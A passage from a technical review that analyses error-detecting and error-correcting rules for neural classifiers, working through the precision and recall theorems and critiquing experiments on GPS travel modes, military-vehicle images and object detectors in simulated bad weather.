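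The first factor, s / (1 − s), depends only on how often the rule applies. It scales the change but can't reverse it, so the sign depends on the second factor. Deleting the labels therefore raises precision if and only if `c > 1 − p`, which means that errors are more frequent among the labels the rule covers than among all the labels.

This condition is very easy to meet when the network is good. If 80% of the network's labels are right, a rule that is correct 25% of the time will raise precision slightly, even though three of every four labels it deletes were right. A rule with a confidence of 0.5 helps any network whose precision is above 0.5. An improvement in precision is therefore weak evidence that a rule describes an error mode.

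Shakarian and colleagues define a condition as "error detecting" if the network's precision is no higher when the condition holds. They prove that this is equivalent to precision not falling after deletion. Because the definition includes equality, it allows conditions unrelated to errors. For example, if the network is wrong on exactly 20% of the tracks with an even file number and on exactly 20% of the rest, then "has an even file number" counts as an error-detecting condition under their definition, but the strict inequality above excludes it.

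Recall can only stay the same or fall, because deletion never adds a label. With r for the network's recall, the loss is

`r − new recall = (1 − c) × s × r / p`

Here (1 − c) × s = 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.045 is the share of bus labels that the rule deletes by mistake. Multiplying by r / p converts this from a share of the network's bus labels into a share of the real bus journeys. There are 1,000 of each, so r / p is 1 and recall falls from 0.80 to 0.755. A rule with a confidence of 1 would not lower recall.

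The gain in precision also doesn't measure how many errors the rule misses. The bus rule finds 105 of the 200 wrong labels, so 95 remain among the 850 labels that the program keeps. A reader who treated the rule as a full description of when the bus label fails would overlook almost half of the failures.

A further result, Corollary 4.1, concerns how often a condition can hold. If it is error detecting, then

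`P(cond | α ∈ f) ≤ P(cond | α ∈ f, α ∉ gt)`

In other words, the condition is at least as common among the network's errors as among all its labels. For the bus rule, 0.15 is less than 105 out of 200, or 0.525. In the text next to the corollary, Shakarian and colleagues write that one can judge the power of a condition by looking only at data "where the model was correct". The formula doesn't support this, since α ∉ gt picks out the cases where the model was wrong. Correct cases give only a lower limit on how common the condition is among all labels. The bus rule covers 45 of the 800 correct labels, or about 0.056. The mistake is only in the wording, but it matters to anyone applying the result, because an analyst can work out the most that a condition could affect from failures alone, but not from successes alone.

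### Choosing a new label

Knowing that a label is wrong is often not enough to find the right one. Shakarian and colleagues noticed this in earlier experiments, where detection seemed easier than correction, and proved a theorem about it. Suppose a correction rule changes the label α to β whenever a condition holds. If

`P(β ∈ gt | α ∈ f, cond) ≤ P(β ∈ gt | β ∈ f)`

then the change can't raise the precision of β. The left side is the share of the relabelled items that really are β. The right side is the precision that β had before. Mixing in a batch of items that is less pure than the existing ones makes the whole less pure.

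They explain the difficulty with the example of a network that can't tell certain items apart. Suppose that of the 150 items labeled "bus" that the rule covers, 45 are buses, 40 are cars, 35 are bicycles and 30 are trains. The label is wrong 70% of the time, but it is still the best single guess, because changing all 150 to "car" would leave 40 correct instead of 45. The rule detects errors well but offers no way to correct them. This couldn't happen with only two possible labels, since an item that isn't one must be the other.

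The theorem covers only the precision of β, although Chuprov and colleagues cite it as showing that accurate detection "may lead to poorer overall performance" when no suitable new label is available. Precision can fall while overall results improve. Suppose that 90 of the 150 tracks are cars and that the network had labelled 400 other tracks as cars, 300 of them correctly. Relabelling all 150 as cars lowers the precision of car from 0.75 to 390 out of 550, about 0.71, but raises the number of correct labels among the 150 from 45 to 90. Relabelling improves overall accuracy if more of the items that the rule covers are truly β than α.

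CorrRuleLearn, Xi and colleagues' algorithm for correction rules, uses the stricter comparison. It ranks pairs of a condition and an old label by their confidence, here the share of items that really belong to β, and rejects every pair whose confidence doesn't exceed the precision of β. A pair with a confidence of 0.60 for car would be rejected, even if it would double the number of correct labels. For each remaining pair, the algorithm compares adding it to a growing list with removing it from a shrinking one. It uses only conditions that the detection rules have already selected, so that correction reduces recall no further than detection does.

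Xi and colleagues justify the focus on confidence with a theorem that a correction rule raises both precision and recall if and only if its confidence rises. This is true if the number of relabelled items stays the same, but it can fail if that number changes. For example, a rule that relabels 10 items and gets 9 right has higher confidence than one that relabels 100 and gets 80 right, but adds far less to recall.

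### Do contradictions reveal errors in any data?

All these formulas use probabilities for one set of data, and a distribution shift can change p, s and c. Shakarian and colleagues call a condition distribution invariant over a set of distributions if it is error detecting in all of them. They suggest that logical inconsistency "clearly meets these criteria". If they are right, engineers could rely on rules about contradictory labels in places where they have no data.

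The contradiction between toyota and us proves that one of the two labels is wrong, whatever the data. The car rule marks toyota as the error because toyota was usually the wrong label in past data, not because logic requires it.

Suppose that in daylight the network often mistakes Dodges for Toyotas, as in the earlier example, where 18 of 20 contradictions came from a wrong toyota label. At night it recognises the make fairly well but often gets the country wrong. Of its next 100 toyota labels, 60 are right, and 30 of the 100 images also carry the label us. In 24 of those 30 images the car really is a Toyota and the us label is wrong. The rule's confidence is then 6 out of 30, or 0.20, while 40% of all the toyota labels are wrong, so the condition is no longer error detecting. Deleting the 30 toyota labels leaves 70, of which 36 are right, and precision falls from 0.60 to 0.51 even though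 all 30 images contained a contradiction.

A weaker result holds in any data. Among the images with both labels, the share on which toyota is wrong and the share on which us is wrong add up to at least 100%. So at least one of these labels must itself be wrong on half or more of the images, and if the network's usual precision on that label is 0.5 or higher, the contradiction is an error-detecting condition for it. That label can differ between datasets. The rule "toyota or us is wrong" would remain true under every shift in the data, but a program couldn't use it to decide which label to delete.

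Later work on combining several object detectors deals with this openly. *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion* uses the fact that one object can't belong to two classes, and correctly notes that this holds in any new environment. It builds on an earlier system from *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models* (Leiva, Ngu and colleagues, 2025), in which logic identifies conflicts, but a preference for keeping more labels and the networks' own confidence scores resolve them. For each detector and each class, an optimiser decides whether to trust the detector's labels of that class. It tries to keep as many labels as possible while the number of contradictions stays below a limit. If an object still has several labels, the system keeps the one from the detector with the highest confidence score.

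Shakarian and colleagues also propose a more cautious way to think about shifts. If a rule's confidence stays near 0.70 in new data, the rule will help as long as fewer than 70% of the network's labels are wrong. This gives engineers a usable margin, but the night-time example violates the assumption that confidence stays stable. The researchers leave open how consistency could help with correction as well as detection.

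### What the theorems leave out

The identities for precision and recall hold exactly on the data used to compute them, but they don't show how much data is needed to learn a rule that will hold on other data. Selecting among many candidate conditions also makes chance findings likely. If a network is wrong 20% of the time, and 1,000 meaningless conditions each cover 20 of its labels at random, about 30 of the conditions will cover eight or more errors. Their apparent confidence will be at least 0.40, twice the error rate. An algorithm that searches for high-confidence conditions will find them, and only a new count on other data will show that they are meaningless.

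The theorems also treat a condition only as the set of items for which it is true. If `too_fast` covers the same tracks as "the error score is at least 0.8", the two conditions have the same support and confidence and produce the same change in precision and recall, but only `too_fast` gives an engineer something to investigate. In *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion*, rules based on expert knowledge and rules based on error scores led to nearly the same final accuracy, even though they caught different errors. The theorems apply equally to conditions that people understand and conditions that they don't, so they can support the claim that error rules are correct but not that the rules are readable.

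## Tests of error rules on single classifiers

Xi and colleagues first tested error rules on GPS tracks in 2023, and Kricheli and colleagues tested them on images in 2024. In both studies the rules found a large share of a network's mistakes. But most of the rules' conditions were outputs of other neural networks, so a reader can learn less from the rules than their scores suggest.

### Five ways to travel

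Xi and colleagues used GeoLife, a collection of GPS tracks labelled with the true mode of travel (walking, cycling, bus, car or train). Earlier tests had often put pieces of the same journey in both the training data and the test data, which makes a network look better than it is. Xi and colleagues avoided this overlap. They tested three networks: a convolutional network (CNN), which picks up local patterns in a track; LRCN, which adds a memory for longer sequences; and LRCNa, their own extension of LRCN. They describe LRCN as the state of the art, although it was slightly less accurate than the other two on the data without overlap.

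The candidate conditions were the answers of a yes/no network for each mode, plus the speed threshold.

| Network | Precision of the rules | Recall of the rules | F1 of the rules | Network's accuracy without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.987 | 0.982 | 0.984 | 0.755 | 0.755 |
| LRCN | 0.996 | 0.780 | 0.875 | 0.747 | 0.760 |
| LRCNa | 0.999 | 0.941 | 0.969 | 0.751 | 0.763 |

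The detection scores are very high, but accuracy hardly changes. Correction is harder than detection, so some gap is expected, but this one is odd. Out of 1,000 tracks, the CNN labels 245 wrongly. According to the table, the rules catch about 241 of these and flag only about three correct labels. Each of the 241 tracks must belong to one of the four other modes. A program that grouped the flagged tracks by the CNN's label and gave each group its most common true mode would get at least a quarter of them right, or about 60. Accuracy would then be at least 0.81, but the measured gain was zero.

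One possible reason is that CorrRuleLearn, the algorithm for correction rules, rejects a new label unless it would be right more often than that label usually is. The detection and accuracy figures may also come from different settings of ε, the limit on lost recall. Xi and colleagues don't discuss the mismatch. They varied ε for LRCN, and recall never fell by more than the limit.

In a harder test, they removed walking and driving from the training data but kept them in the test data. The networks then had to give every walk a wrong label, and the rules, which came from the same reduced data, couldn't supply the right one. Accuracy still rose by 6.41% for LRCNa, 8.51% for LRCN and 7.76% for the CNN. (These are probably relative gains, since the paper gives the step from 0.747 to 0.760 as 1.7%.)

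Xi and colleagues attribute this improvement to detection. Deleting the label "bus" from a walk doesn't produce a correct label, so the scoring presumably counts "unknown" as correct for a mode that the network never learned. This would suit their purpose, because a system that marks a scooter as unknown is more useful than one that labels it a bicycle. If so, the 8.51% measures something different from the accuracy gains in the table.

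The researchers also added some walking and driving tracks to the data used to learn the rules. With 20% of these tracks, accuracy reached 0.65 for all three networks, an improvement of 17 to 18%, without any change to the networks' weights. Retraining the networks on the same tracks would be a useful comparison, since the new examples might have helped just as much without rules.

### What the US government tested

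Xi and colleagues developed their method for HAYSTAC, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA that models normal human movement to detect unusual activity. Their paper shows the travel-mode classifier as part of a platform "deployed for government testing", which could suggest that the government tested the error rules.

The documented test covered another part of the platform, which generates artificial journeys. Bavikadi, Aditya and colleagues (2024) report in *Geospatial Trajectory Generation via Efficient Abduction* that evaluators mixed 113 of these journeys with other simulated movements in Knoxville, Singapore, Los Angeles and San Francisco. Nine anomaly detectors then searched for the artificial journeys. In most cases the probability of detection was below 0.40, which met the government's standard. This part of the platform uses logical rules, but they describe people's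 routines, for example that going from a school to a barn is unusual.

The early government tests involved only one mode of transport. Xi and colleagues built the classifier to prepare for journeys with several modes, but they had no true labels from the government's application to check it against. According to IARPA's *HAYSTAC* (2025), the programme's targets are to identify 80% of anomalous activity and to generate normal activity that is only 10% detectable. Neither target would measure whether an error rule is correct or readable. In the 2025 version of their paper, Xi and colleagues list human validation of the rules as future work.

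### Vehicles, animals and everyday objects

To study broad and narrow labels, Kricheli and colleagues collected 9,444 pictures of military vehicles and used ImageNet50 and OpenImage36, which are subsets of two well-known collections.

Besides the rule for tanks, the paper gives one for self-propelled artillery, which marks that broad label as wrong unless the narrow label is 2S19-MSTA, BM-30, D-30, Tornado or TOS-1. Other rules use the broad label to check the narrow one, such as a rule that marks T-14 as wrong if the broad label is anything but tank. These rules depend on how the dataset groups vehicles. The D-30, for example, is normally a towed gun, so an expert might well object to the artillery rule even though it is correct for this dataset.

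The researchers compared three ways to predict whether an image has at least one wrong label. The first was a neural network with the same design as the one under test, retrained to predict errors. The other two were the older rule learner, DetRuleLearn, and their own, RatioDetRuleLearn.

| Images | F1 of the neural predictor | F1 of DetRuleLearn | F1 of RatioDetRuleLearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 0.8018 | 0.8262 | 0.8317 |
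| ImageNet50 | 0.6896 | 0.7278 | 0.7778 |
| OpenImage36 | 0.6365 | 0.4646 | 0.6583 |

RatioDetRuleLearn did best on all three datasets. It beat the older learner by only about half a percentage point on military vehicles, but the older learner did very badly on OpenImage36. Both learners chose from the same candidate conditions, so the comparison is a fair test of how they choose.

The comparison with the neural predictor is less fair, because the rules could use the outputs of a second network and of many yes/no networks, while the predictor had only the image. To show that rules as such are better than a black box, a test would have to give a black box the same information. The results do show that readable rules with this extra information can find errors at least as well as an ordinary neural predictor.

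F1 can also look high when errors are common. On OpenImage36, the network in the retraining experiment described below gets the narrow label wrong on 42% of the images. If the error test used a similar network, flagging every image would give an F1 of about 0.60, not far below the 0.6583 of the best rules. The difference is clearer in balanced accuracy, the average of the share of errors flagged and the share of correct images not flagged, which is 50% for flagging everything and 66.63% for the rules.

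### Recovering the hierarchy

When a rule's condition is a narrow label from the same network, the rule also expresses a constraint, such as that nothing is both a tank and a Tornado. Kricheli and colleagues had withheld the hierarchy from the learner, so they could check how much of it the rules recovered.

In the ImageNet50 run on PyPI's *PyEDCR* page, every constraint that RatioDetRuleLearn recovered was correct, but it found only 59% of those in the hierarchy. Gaps are unavoidable because the algorithm adds a condition only if it covers new errors. It therefore can't learn that two labels exclude each other if the network never gives both to one image.

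Recovering the hierarchy is good evidence that the learned rules can express real structure. It's less impressive as a discovery, because the training images already have correct broad and narrow labels. With clean data, counting which narrow labels occur with which broad ones would reveal the whole hierarchy.

In the noise test, Kricheli and colleagues chose some of the narrow classes, replaced their labels in the training data with labels from the remaining classes, and left out all conditions that involved them. A photograph of a T-72 might then be labeled a T-14 or a rocket launcher. The researchers retrained everything from scratch and repeated this with increasing shares of the classes. The scores for finding errors and for recovering constraints both fell gradually. This is a practical strength, because developers often have incomplete lists of classes.

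### Retraining with the recovered constraints

Kricheli and colleagues then retrained the networks with the recovered constraints as penalties, using Logic Tensor Networks.

| Images | Narrow label correct | Broad label correct | Images with contradictory labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 54.35% → 62.43% | 77.24% → 82.17% | 126 → 87 of 1,621 |
| ImageNet50 | 85.76% → 86.29% | 93.52% → 93.57% | 25 → 22 of 2,100 |
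| OpenImage36 | 57.68% → 60.11% | 90.15% → 91.21% | 362 → 208 of 12,002 |

The improvement on military vehicles is substantial. On ImageNet50, it is about 11 more correct narrow labels and one more correct broad label, which could easily be due to chance.

It's not clear how much of the improvement the constraints caused. On military vehicles, about 131 more images received the right narrow label, but the number of contradictory images fell by only 39. The constraints may have helped indirectly by changing what the network learned about all the vehicles. The new training procedure may also have helped for other reasons. A control with the same procedure but without the constraints would distinguish these explanations, and a run with the complete, correct hierarchy would show how much the gaps in the recovered one hurt performance.

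Retraining also makes the old rules out of date, because they describe when the original network fails. An engineer who wants to know when the improved network fails has to learn new rules and repeat the counts.

### Which conditions catch the errors?

Readers can learn more about an error from some of the conditions in these studies than from others. If a network labels an image both "tank" and "Tornado" (a rocket launcher), the reader can see that it has confused the two. If the condition is that a second network disagrees, the reader learns when to doubt the label but not what is wrong with it.

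Some rules are only partly informative. For example, a rule may mark the label T-72 as wrong when the second network predicts T-90. This identifies two vehicles that are easy to confuse, but an engineer with labelled data can get the same information from a confusion matrix, a table of how often each true label receives each predicted one. The speed threshold for GPS tracks is more informative because it concerns the journey itself. Anyone can understand why the label "walk" is wrong for a journey at 60 km/h.

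Neither study reports how many errors each kind of condition caught. For the images, the number with contradictory labels limits how many errors the rules could have caught through contradictions. The estimate is most precise for the ImageNet50 run with the published software. The rules' accuracy (89.0%), precision (81.65%) and recall (74.31%) imply that about 545 of the 2,100 images had at least one wrong label and that the rules caught about 405 of them. Only 133 images had contradictory labels, so conditions that involve other networks must have caught at least 272 of the 405, or two thirds.

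The same reasoning gives the best F1 that a perfect detector of contradictions could reach without any other conditions:

| Images | Contradictory images | Images with a wrong label | Best F1 from contradictions alone | F1 with all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 126 | at least 740 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| ImageNet50 (software run) | 133 | about 545 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| OpenImage36 | 362 | at least 5,079 | 0.13 | 0.66 |

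Contradictions are the easiest conditions to read, but they can explain only a small part of the rules' success. For military vehicles and OpenImage36, the counts come from the networks in the retraining experiment, which may differ from those in the error test, but the gaps are so wide that moderate differences wouldn't change the conclusion.

This also affects how to classify the method. In *Artificial Metacognition*, Shakarian (2026) distinguishes between monitoring a model with another model for the same task and checking whether its results are consistent. He cites the work of Kricheli and colleagues as an example of the second approach. That fits the rules they print, but most of the errors in the ImageNet50 run can only have been found by using other models.

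For the GPS tracks, there isn't even an upper limit of this kind. Xi and colleagues give no separate result for the speed threshold, so the yes/no networks may account for nearly all of the overall result.

The method began with these two studies. *Metal Price Spike Prediction via a Neurosymbolic Ensemble Approach* (2024) later applied it to metal prices, and researchers have also applied it to language models' mathematical answers, in 2025, and to combinations of several object detectors. The work on metal prices can't be used to compare the kinds of condition, since Shakarian and colleagues list other models as the only source of its conditions.

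*Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models* comes closest to a separate test. A small language model turned word problems into equations, and a larger one revised those that a detector flagged. One detector checked only whether the equations had a solution, which resembles a check for contradictory labels because equations that can't all be true must contain a mistake. A second used learned rules about the equations' complexity and the disagreement among ten answers to the same problem. A third combined the two.

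| Detector | Algebra problems (DRAW-1K): F1 | Sent for revision | Final accuracy | School problems (GSM-8K): F1 | Sent for revision | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvability only | 0.71 | 13% | 86.1% | 0.64 | 21% | 69.5% |
| Learned rules only | 0.36 | 28% | 83.5% | 0.67 | 31% | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.59 | 36% | 85.7% | 0.71 | 43% | 74.4% |

The paper recommends the combination, which did best on the school problems. On the algebra problems, however, the simple solvability check found errors much more reliably than either alternative. It also led to slightly better final answers, with about a third as many revisions as the combination.

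The paper's separate tests of complexity and of disagreement among answers appear to have kept the solvability check on, so they don't isolate either group of conditions.

Applying these results to images would be risky, because unsolvable equations made up about half of all the errors on the algebra problems, whereas contradictory labels could reveal at most about a quarter of the errors in any of the three image collections. Repeating Kricheli and colleagues' experiment with each kind of condition on its own could settle the question for images.

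## Tests of error rules in unfamiliar conditions

Xi and colleagues and Kricheli and colleagues mostly tested their rules on data that resembled the training data. A drone team surveying a city after a storm has a harder problem, because nobody has labelled images of that city in that weather. The team has to learn error rules from the images that trained the detector, and the weather may cause new mistakes that those rules don't cover. A network also usually makes fewer mistakes on its training images than on new ones, which leaves the team fewer examples to learn rules from.

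### A simulated city in bad weather

*Multiple Distribution Shift* (Ngu, Taparia and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset for studying this problem. A simulator generates aerial images of a city from random positions, with adjustable amounts of rain, snow, fog, dust and falling maple leaves. Every object belongs to one of four classes: pedestrian, vehicle, construction or nature. There are six training sets of 1,000 images each. One has no weather effects, and each of the others has one strong effect and low settings for the rest. The researchers trained a separate object detector on each set to draw boxes around objects and label them.

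The test images combine several strong effects. Ngu and colleagues made three such test sets, and Leiva and colleagues later added twelve. In AM_1, one of the hardest, all the weather effects have the same intensity.

On new images with familiar weather, the six detectors had F1 scores between 0.67 and 0.73. On the first mixed test set, five of them fell to between 0.55 and 0.57, and the sixth, which was trained without rain, snow or other weather effects, fell to 0.31. The training images for the other five included at least a little of every effect, so for them the mixed test set mainly added new combinations.

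Because the city stays the same, any loss of accuracy must come from the weather. But this is an easier test than a real deployment, where the buildings, vehicles and camera may also be new.

### Error rules for one detector at a time

Ngu and colleagues ran each detector with and without error rules. They learned the rules with DetRuleLearn from the detector's own training images, with ε, the limit on lost recall, at a generous 0.5. They give two examples of candidate conditions. One requires the colours inside a box to be green, presumably for the class nature, and the other states that pedestrians and vehicles should not overlap. This table shows the scores without rules and then with them:

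| Weather in training | Set 1: precision | Set 1: recall | Set 2: precision | Set 2: recall | Set 3: precision | Set 3: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 → 0.62 | 0.27 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.54 | 0.14 → 0.13 | 0.50 → 0.65 | 0.35 → 0.30 |
| Snow | 0.59 → 0.61 | 0.55 → 0.50 | 0.44 → 0.47 | 0.26 → 0.25 | 0.63 → 0.65 | 0.52 → 0.49 |
| Dust | 0.59 → 0.61 | 0.54 → 0.49 | 0.43 → 0.46 | 0.25 → 0.24 | 0.58 → 0.60 | 0.47 → 0.43 |
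| Maple leaves, rain or fog | no change | no change | no change | no change | no change | no change |

The second set contains 12,466 objects. If the scores pool all four classes, the no-weather detector returned about 10,900 labels on this set, of which only about 1,750 were right. The rules removed roughly 7,900 labels, of which little more than 100 were right. Rules from clear-weather images thus removed more than four fifths of the errors in weather that the detector had never seen, with very few false alarms.

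The rules helped the other detectors much less. For snow and dust, precision rose by only 0.02 or 0.03, recall fell by 0.01 to 0.05, and F1 stayed the same or fell. For the remaining three, the scores with and without the rules were identical to two decimal places on every test set. Ngu and colleagues don't explain why, but the rules evidently removed few or no labels.

Their paper also doesn't show which conditions caught the no-weather detector's errors. The dataset's web page, Arizona State University's *Error Correction through Multimodal Interpretable Meta Conditions*, illustrates that the snow detector has trouble telling maple leaves from pedestrians. If the no-weather detector made the same mistake, a condition about overlapping pedestrians and vehicles could catch many of these errors, since leaves also drift in front of cars. An engineer would need counts for each condition to know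 whether it did.

Detectors give each label a confidence score, and simply deleting the labels with low scores might also have worked. Doing so usually raises precision and lowers recall, as the rules do. Ngu and colleagues don't compare the two methods, so their results show that the rules found errors in new weather, but not that symbolic conditions were needed to find them.

### Accepting labels within a contradiction budget

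Error rules can only remove labels, so a single detector with rules can't recover an object it lost. Leiva and colleagues therefore combined all six detectors, hoping that one would correctly label what another got wrong. Each detector keeps its own error rules, and the optimiser mentioned earlier then chooses among the remaining labels. The researchers call this abduction, which means reasoning from observations to the assumptions that best explain them, in this case assumptions about which detectors to trust.

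Suppose that a bush appears in an image. The snow detector labels it pedestrian, and the maple-leaf detector labels it nature. (The example is invented.) The program first applies the error rules. If the snow detector has a rule that pedestrian labels are wrong on unusually large boxes, and the bush is large enough, the pedestrian label disappears and nature remains. If no rule applies, there are four options:

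| Accepted | Labels on the bush | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Both | pedestrian, nature | 1 |
| Snow detector only | pedestrian | 0 |
| Maple-leaf detector only | nature | 0 |
| Neither | none | 0 |

With δ (delta) for the contradiction budget, the optimiser's task is this:

`maximise labels, subject to contradictions ≤ δ × labels`

If δ is 0, the optimiser can't accept both labels, and the two single labels tie. Other objects break the tie, because the program accepts or rejects all of a detector's labels of one class together. Suppose there are 230 objects, and the maple-leaf detector labels 30 of them pedestrian and 200 nature. The snow detector labels the same 30 pedestrian, along with ten that the maple-leaf detector labels nature. It labels another 150 nature and misses the remaining 40. Rejecting all of the snow detector's pedestrian labels leaves 230 labels without a contradiction,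 while rejecting all of the maple-leaf detector's nature labels leaves only 190, so the optimiser chooses the first option. It would do the same if the ten disputed objects were pedestrians, because it counts labels and has no access to the true classes.

With δ at 0.1, the program could accept all 240 labels, because that many labels allows 24 contradictions and there are only ten. A tie-breaker then gives each disputed object the label with the higher confidence score.

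Leiva and colleagues tested an exact optimiser and a faster greedy search. Removing the tie-breaker did not change the exact optimiser's scores, but it lowered the greedy search's F1 by 10 to 17%. The greedy search's performance therefore depends on the networks' own confidence as well as logic.

### Does the optimiser beat a vote?

The exact optimiser had the highest F1 on all fifteen test sets, tying with the greedy search on one. Its average relative gain over the best single detector was about 13.6%. On AM_1 it scored 0.21, compared with 0.18 for the best detector and 0.05 for a majority vote.

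The best single detector is a demanding comparison, because picking it requires the true labels of the test images, which a drone team wouldn't have. But Leiva and colleagues gave their own method a similar advantage. They explored values of δ on the test sets and based their results on the ones they call "optimal", so a team that had to fix δ in advance might do somewhat worse.

The majority vote is a much weaker comparison than it should be. In August 2026, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models*, repeated the experiment with six newer detectors and several kinds of vote. These are the F1 scores from both studies:

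| Test set | 2026 AAAI paper: best detector | Majority vote | Exact optimiser | Follow-up: best detector | Plurality vote | Exact optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDS-A_1 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| UM_1 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| MM_1 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| AM_1 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| HUM_1 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
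| Average of 15 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The plurality vote in the follow-up takes the most common label among the detectors that found the object and breaks ties by confidence. It averages 0.64, compared with 0.63 and 0.64 for the two versions of the optimiser. A method that uses no logic therefore provides most of the benefit of combining detectors.

In bad weather, the result of a vote depends heavily on how it treats detectors that found nothing. If two detectors label an object "vehicle" and four miss it, a plurality vote returns "vehicle", but a stricter vote that counts each miss as a vote for "no object" returns nothing. With the same detectors, the stricter vote in the follow-up averages only 0.46. The earlier majority vote may have failed for a similar reason, although Leiva and colleagues describe it only as choosing the most common class.

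The majority vote's scores are also odd. For every other method in the results, accuracy equals `F1 / (2 − F1)`, apart from rounding. On the first test set, the majority vote has an F1 of 0.28, which would give an accuracy of 0.16 by this formula, but its reported accuracy is 0.34. Its F1, its accuracy or both must have been calculated differently, so the large margin over voting in the AAAI paper is not reliable evidence for the optimiser.

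The follow-up also argues that the optimiser is harder to attack than the plurality vote. When an attacker tried to make three detectors agree on the same wrong label for 90% of the objects, the optimiser had an average F1 of 0.42, compared with 0.35 for the plurality vote.

Its one test on real photographs used pairs of colour and infrared images of traffic, with one detector for each type of image. The detectors contradicted each other on almost no objects, so the optimiser had almost nothing to resolve. The optimiser scored 0.672, the same as the plurality vote and slightly below the infrared detector alone at 0.680. Checking for contradictions is useful only if detectors make different mistakes, and two detectors trained on the same scenes may make the same ones.

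### Help from the true labels

Both studies used information about the test images that a drone team wouldn't have. Leiva and colleagues compared boxes from different detectors with the true boxes to decide which ones belonged to the same object. A detection counted if the area it shared with the true box was more than 90% of the area the two covered together. If no detection met this threshold, the program took the best remaining box, so each real object could still receive a label.

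The follow-up removed all detections that matched no real object before combining the rest. Its supplement describes keeping them as separate objects, which contradicts the main text, but its conclusion lists finding them "without an oracle" as future work. For the six weather detectors, removing these detections reduces the task to correcting the labels of real objects.

If a detector mistook a maple leaf for a pedestrian, the researchers would have deleted that detection before the test because it matched no real object. Such false detections may be one of the most important error modes in the dataset, given how many wrong labels the no-weather detector produced in Ngu and colleagues' experiment. A rescue team would have to deal with them, but the combined systems' scores in the follow-up don't show how well those systems would handle them.

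### Replacing readable conditions with a score

The earlier error rules used conditions devised by a person. The follow-up gives two examples: the centre of a pedestrian's box lies on the street, or the area of a box is far from the average for its class. The first condition requires a map of which parts of the image are street. Such a map is easy to obtain in a simulator, but in an unfamiliar city another neural network would probably have to draw it, and the bad weather could cause errors in that network too.

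The follow-up replaces these conditions with a single requirement that the random forest score described earlier reach a threshold. This score estimates from the detector's internal numbers how likely a label is to be wrong.

The final F1 is nearly the same with either kind of rule. The largest difference was 0.0018, on AM_1, where the readable conditions led to 0.3438 and the scores to 0.3420. But the two kinds of rule flag very different detections. At one setting on the first test set, both flagged the same 405 detections, which is 4.7% of all those flagged. Another 3,347 were flagged only by the scores and 4,921 only by the readable conditions.

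An engineer can still check a score rule in some ways, since it specifies a detector, a class and a threshold, and anyone with labelled data can count how often it is right. A log can also show that the program deleted a particular vehicle label because its score was 0.83 and the threshold was 0.80. This record makes the decision transparent but does not explain what was wrong with the label.

The difference matters most before the system is used in new conditions. Anyone who reads a rule that a pedestrian on the street is probably an error can object that people do cross streets, and may well walk on them after a disaster. A rule that objects in the class "nature" should be green will clearly fail when snow covers the trees. Engineers can foresee both failures without any data from the new environment. Score rules are easier to move to a new environment, but engineers can't foresee in the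 same way how a threshold of 0.80 on a forest model's output will fail there, because nothing in the rule indicates what would raise or lower the score.

Chuprov and colleagues warn that a monitoring system can itself err, and this applies to the forest, which raised few false alarms but missed most errors. Averaged over the six detectors, its precision was 0.74 and its recall 0.19, so as a description of when these detectors fail, it leaves out about four fifths of the failures. It did best on the no-weather detector, with a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.25, and worst on the snow detector, with 0.61 and 0.13.

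The follow-up reasonably argues for the scores on the grounds that the readable conditions are the same for every detector and so can't capture which detector is unreliable where. The finished rules can capture this, however, because the learning algorithm selects conditions separately for each detector. One detector may have a rule about box size that another lacks.

### What would happen without any error rules?

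If two sets of rules flag almost entirely different detections and the final scores are the same, the rules may have little influence on the result. The optimiser could account for nearly all of the performance, or the six detectors could correct each other's errors so well that it makes little difference which labels the rules remove. Running the same optimiser on the same detections without any error rules would test this, but neither paper reports doing so.

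Leiva and colleagues varied how strict the rules were, starting with an ε of 0.01. Even at this low value, a rule could delete thousands of wrong labels if it deleted almost no correct ones, because ε limits only the loss of correct labels. On the first test set, the exact optimiser did best with ε between 0.1 and 0.5, which suggests that the rules helped at least a little.

The column headed "TB" (for tie-breaker) in their appendix probably reports the greedy search without the tie-breaker, because its F1 and accuracy exactly match that run's on at least eleven of the fifteen test sets. The heading makes it look like a run with neither rules nor optimiser.

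The follow-up gives some indirect evidence, because it combined the two kinds of rule by union and by intersection. One of these combinations must have removed only the detections that both kinds flagged. The overlap was so small on the first test set that this combination is probably close to using no rules. On AM_1, both combinations had a best F1 of about 0.33, compared with 0.342 for the scores alone and 0.344 for the readable conditions alone. This suggests that either set of rules adds a little over 0.01 to the best F1. The estimate is rough, because the overlap on AM_1 may be larger.

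The plurality vote reached 0.34 on AM_1 as well, so a system can reach this level without rules. The vote combines the labels differently from the optimiser, so it doesn't show what the optimiser would do without rules.

The best evidence that error rules work in unfamiliar weather is still Ngu and colleagues' simpler experiment. The rules made a large difference to one detector, little difference to two, and no difference to three. If they calculated precision in the usual way, their comparison also includes detections that match no real object.

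### Estimating errors without labels

Error rules can't describe objects that the network missed, because every rule begins with a label that the network returned. Bad weather makes this limitation worse. On the second mixed test set, the no-weather detector correctly found only 14% of the objects, and a complete description of its failures would have to include the other 86%. A team in a new place also can't measure how often its rules are right, because that requires true labels.

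An older line of work deals with both problems differently. Berke, Belledonne and Jara-Ettinger (2020), in *Learning a metacognition for object perception*, introduced MetaGen, a program that estimates how often a detector misses each kind of object and how often it reports one that isn't there. MetaGen relies on object permanence, the assumption that objects continue to exist when nobody sees them, so several views of the same scene must contain the same objects. It uses neither true labels nor access to the detector's internals.

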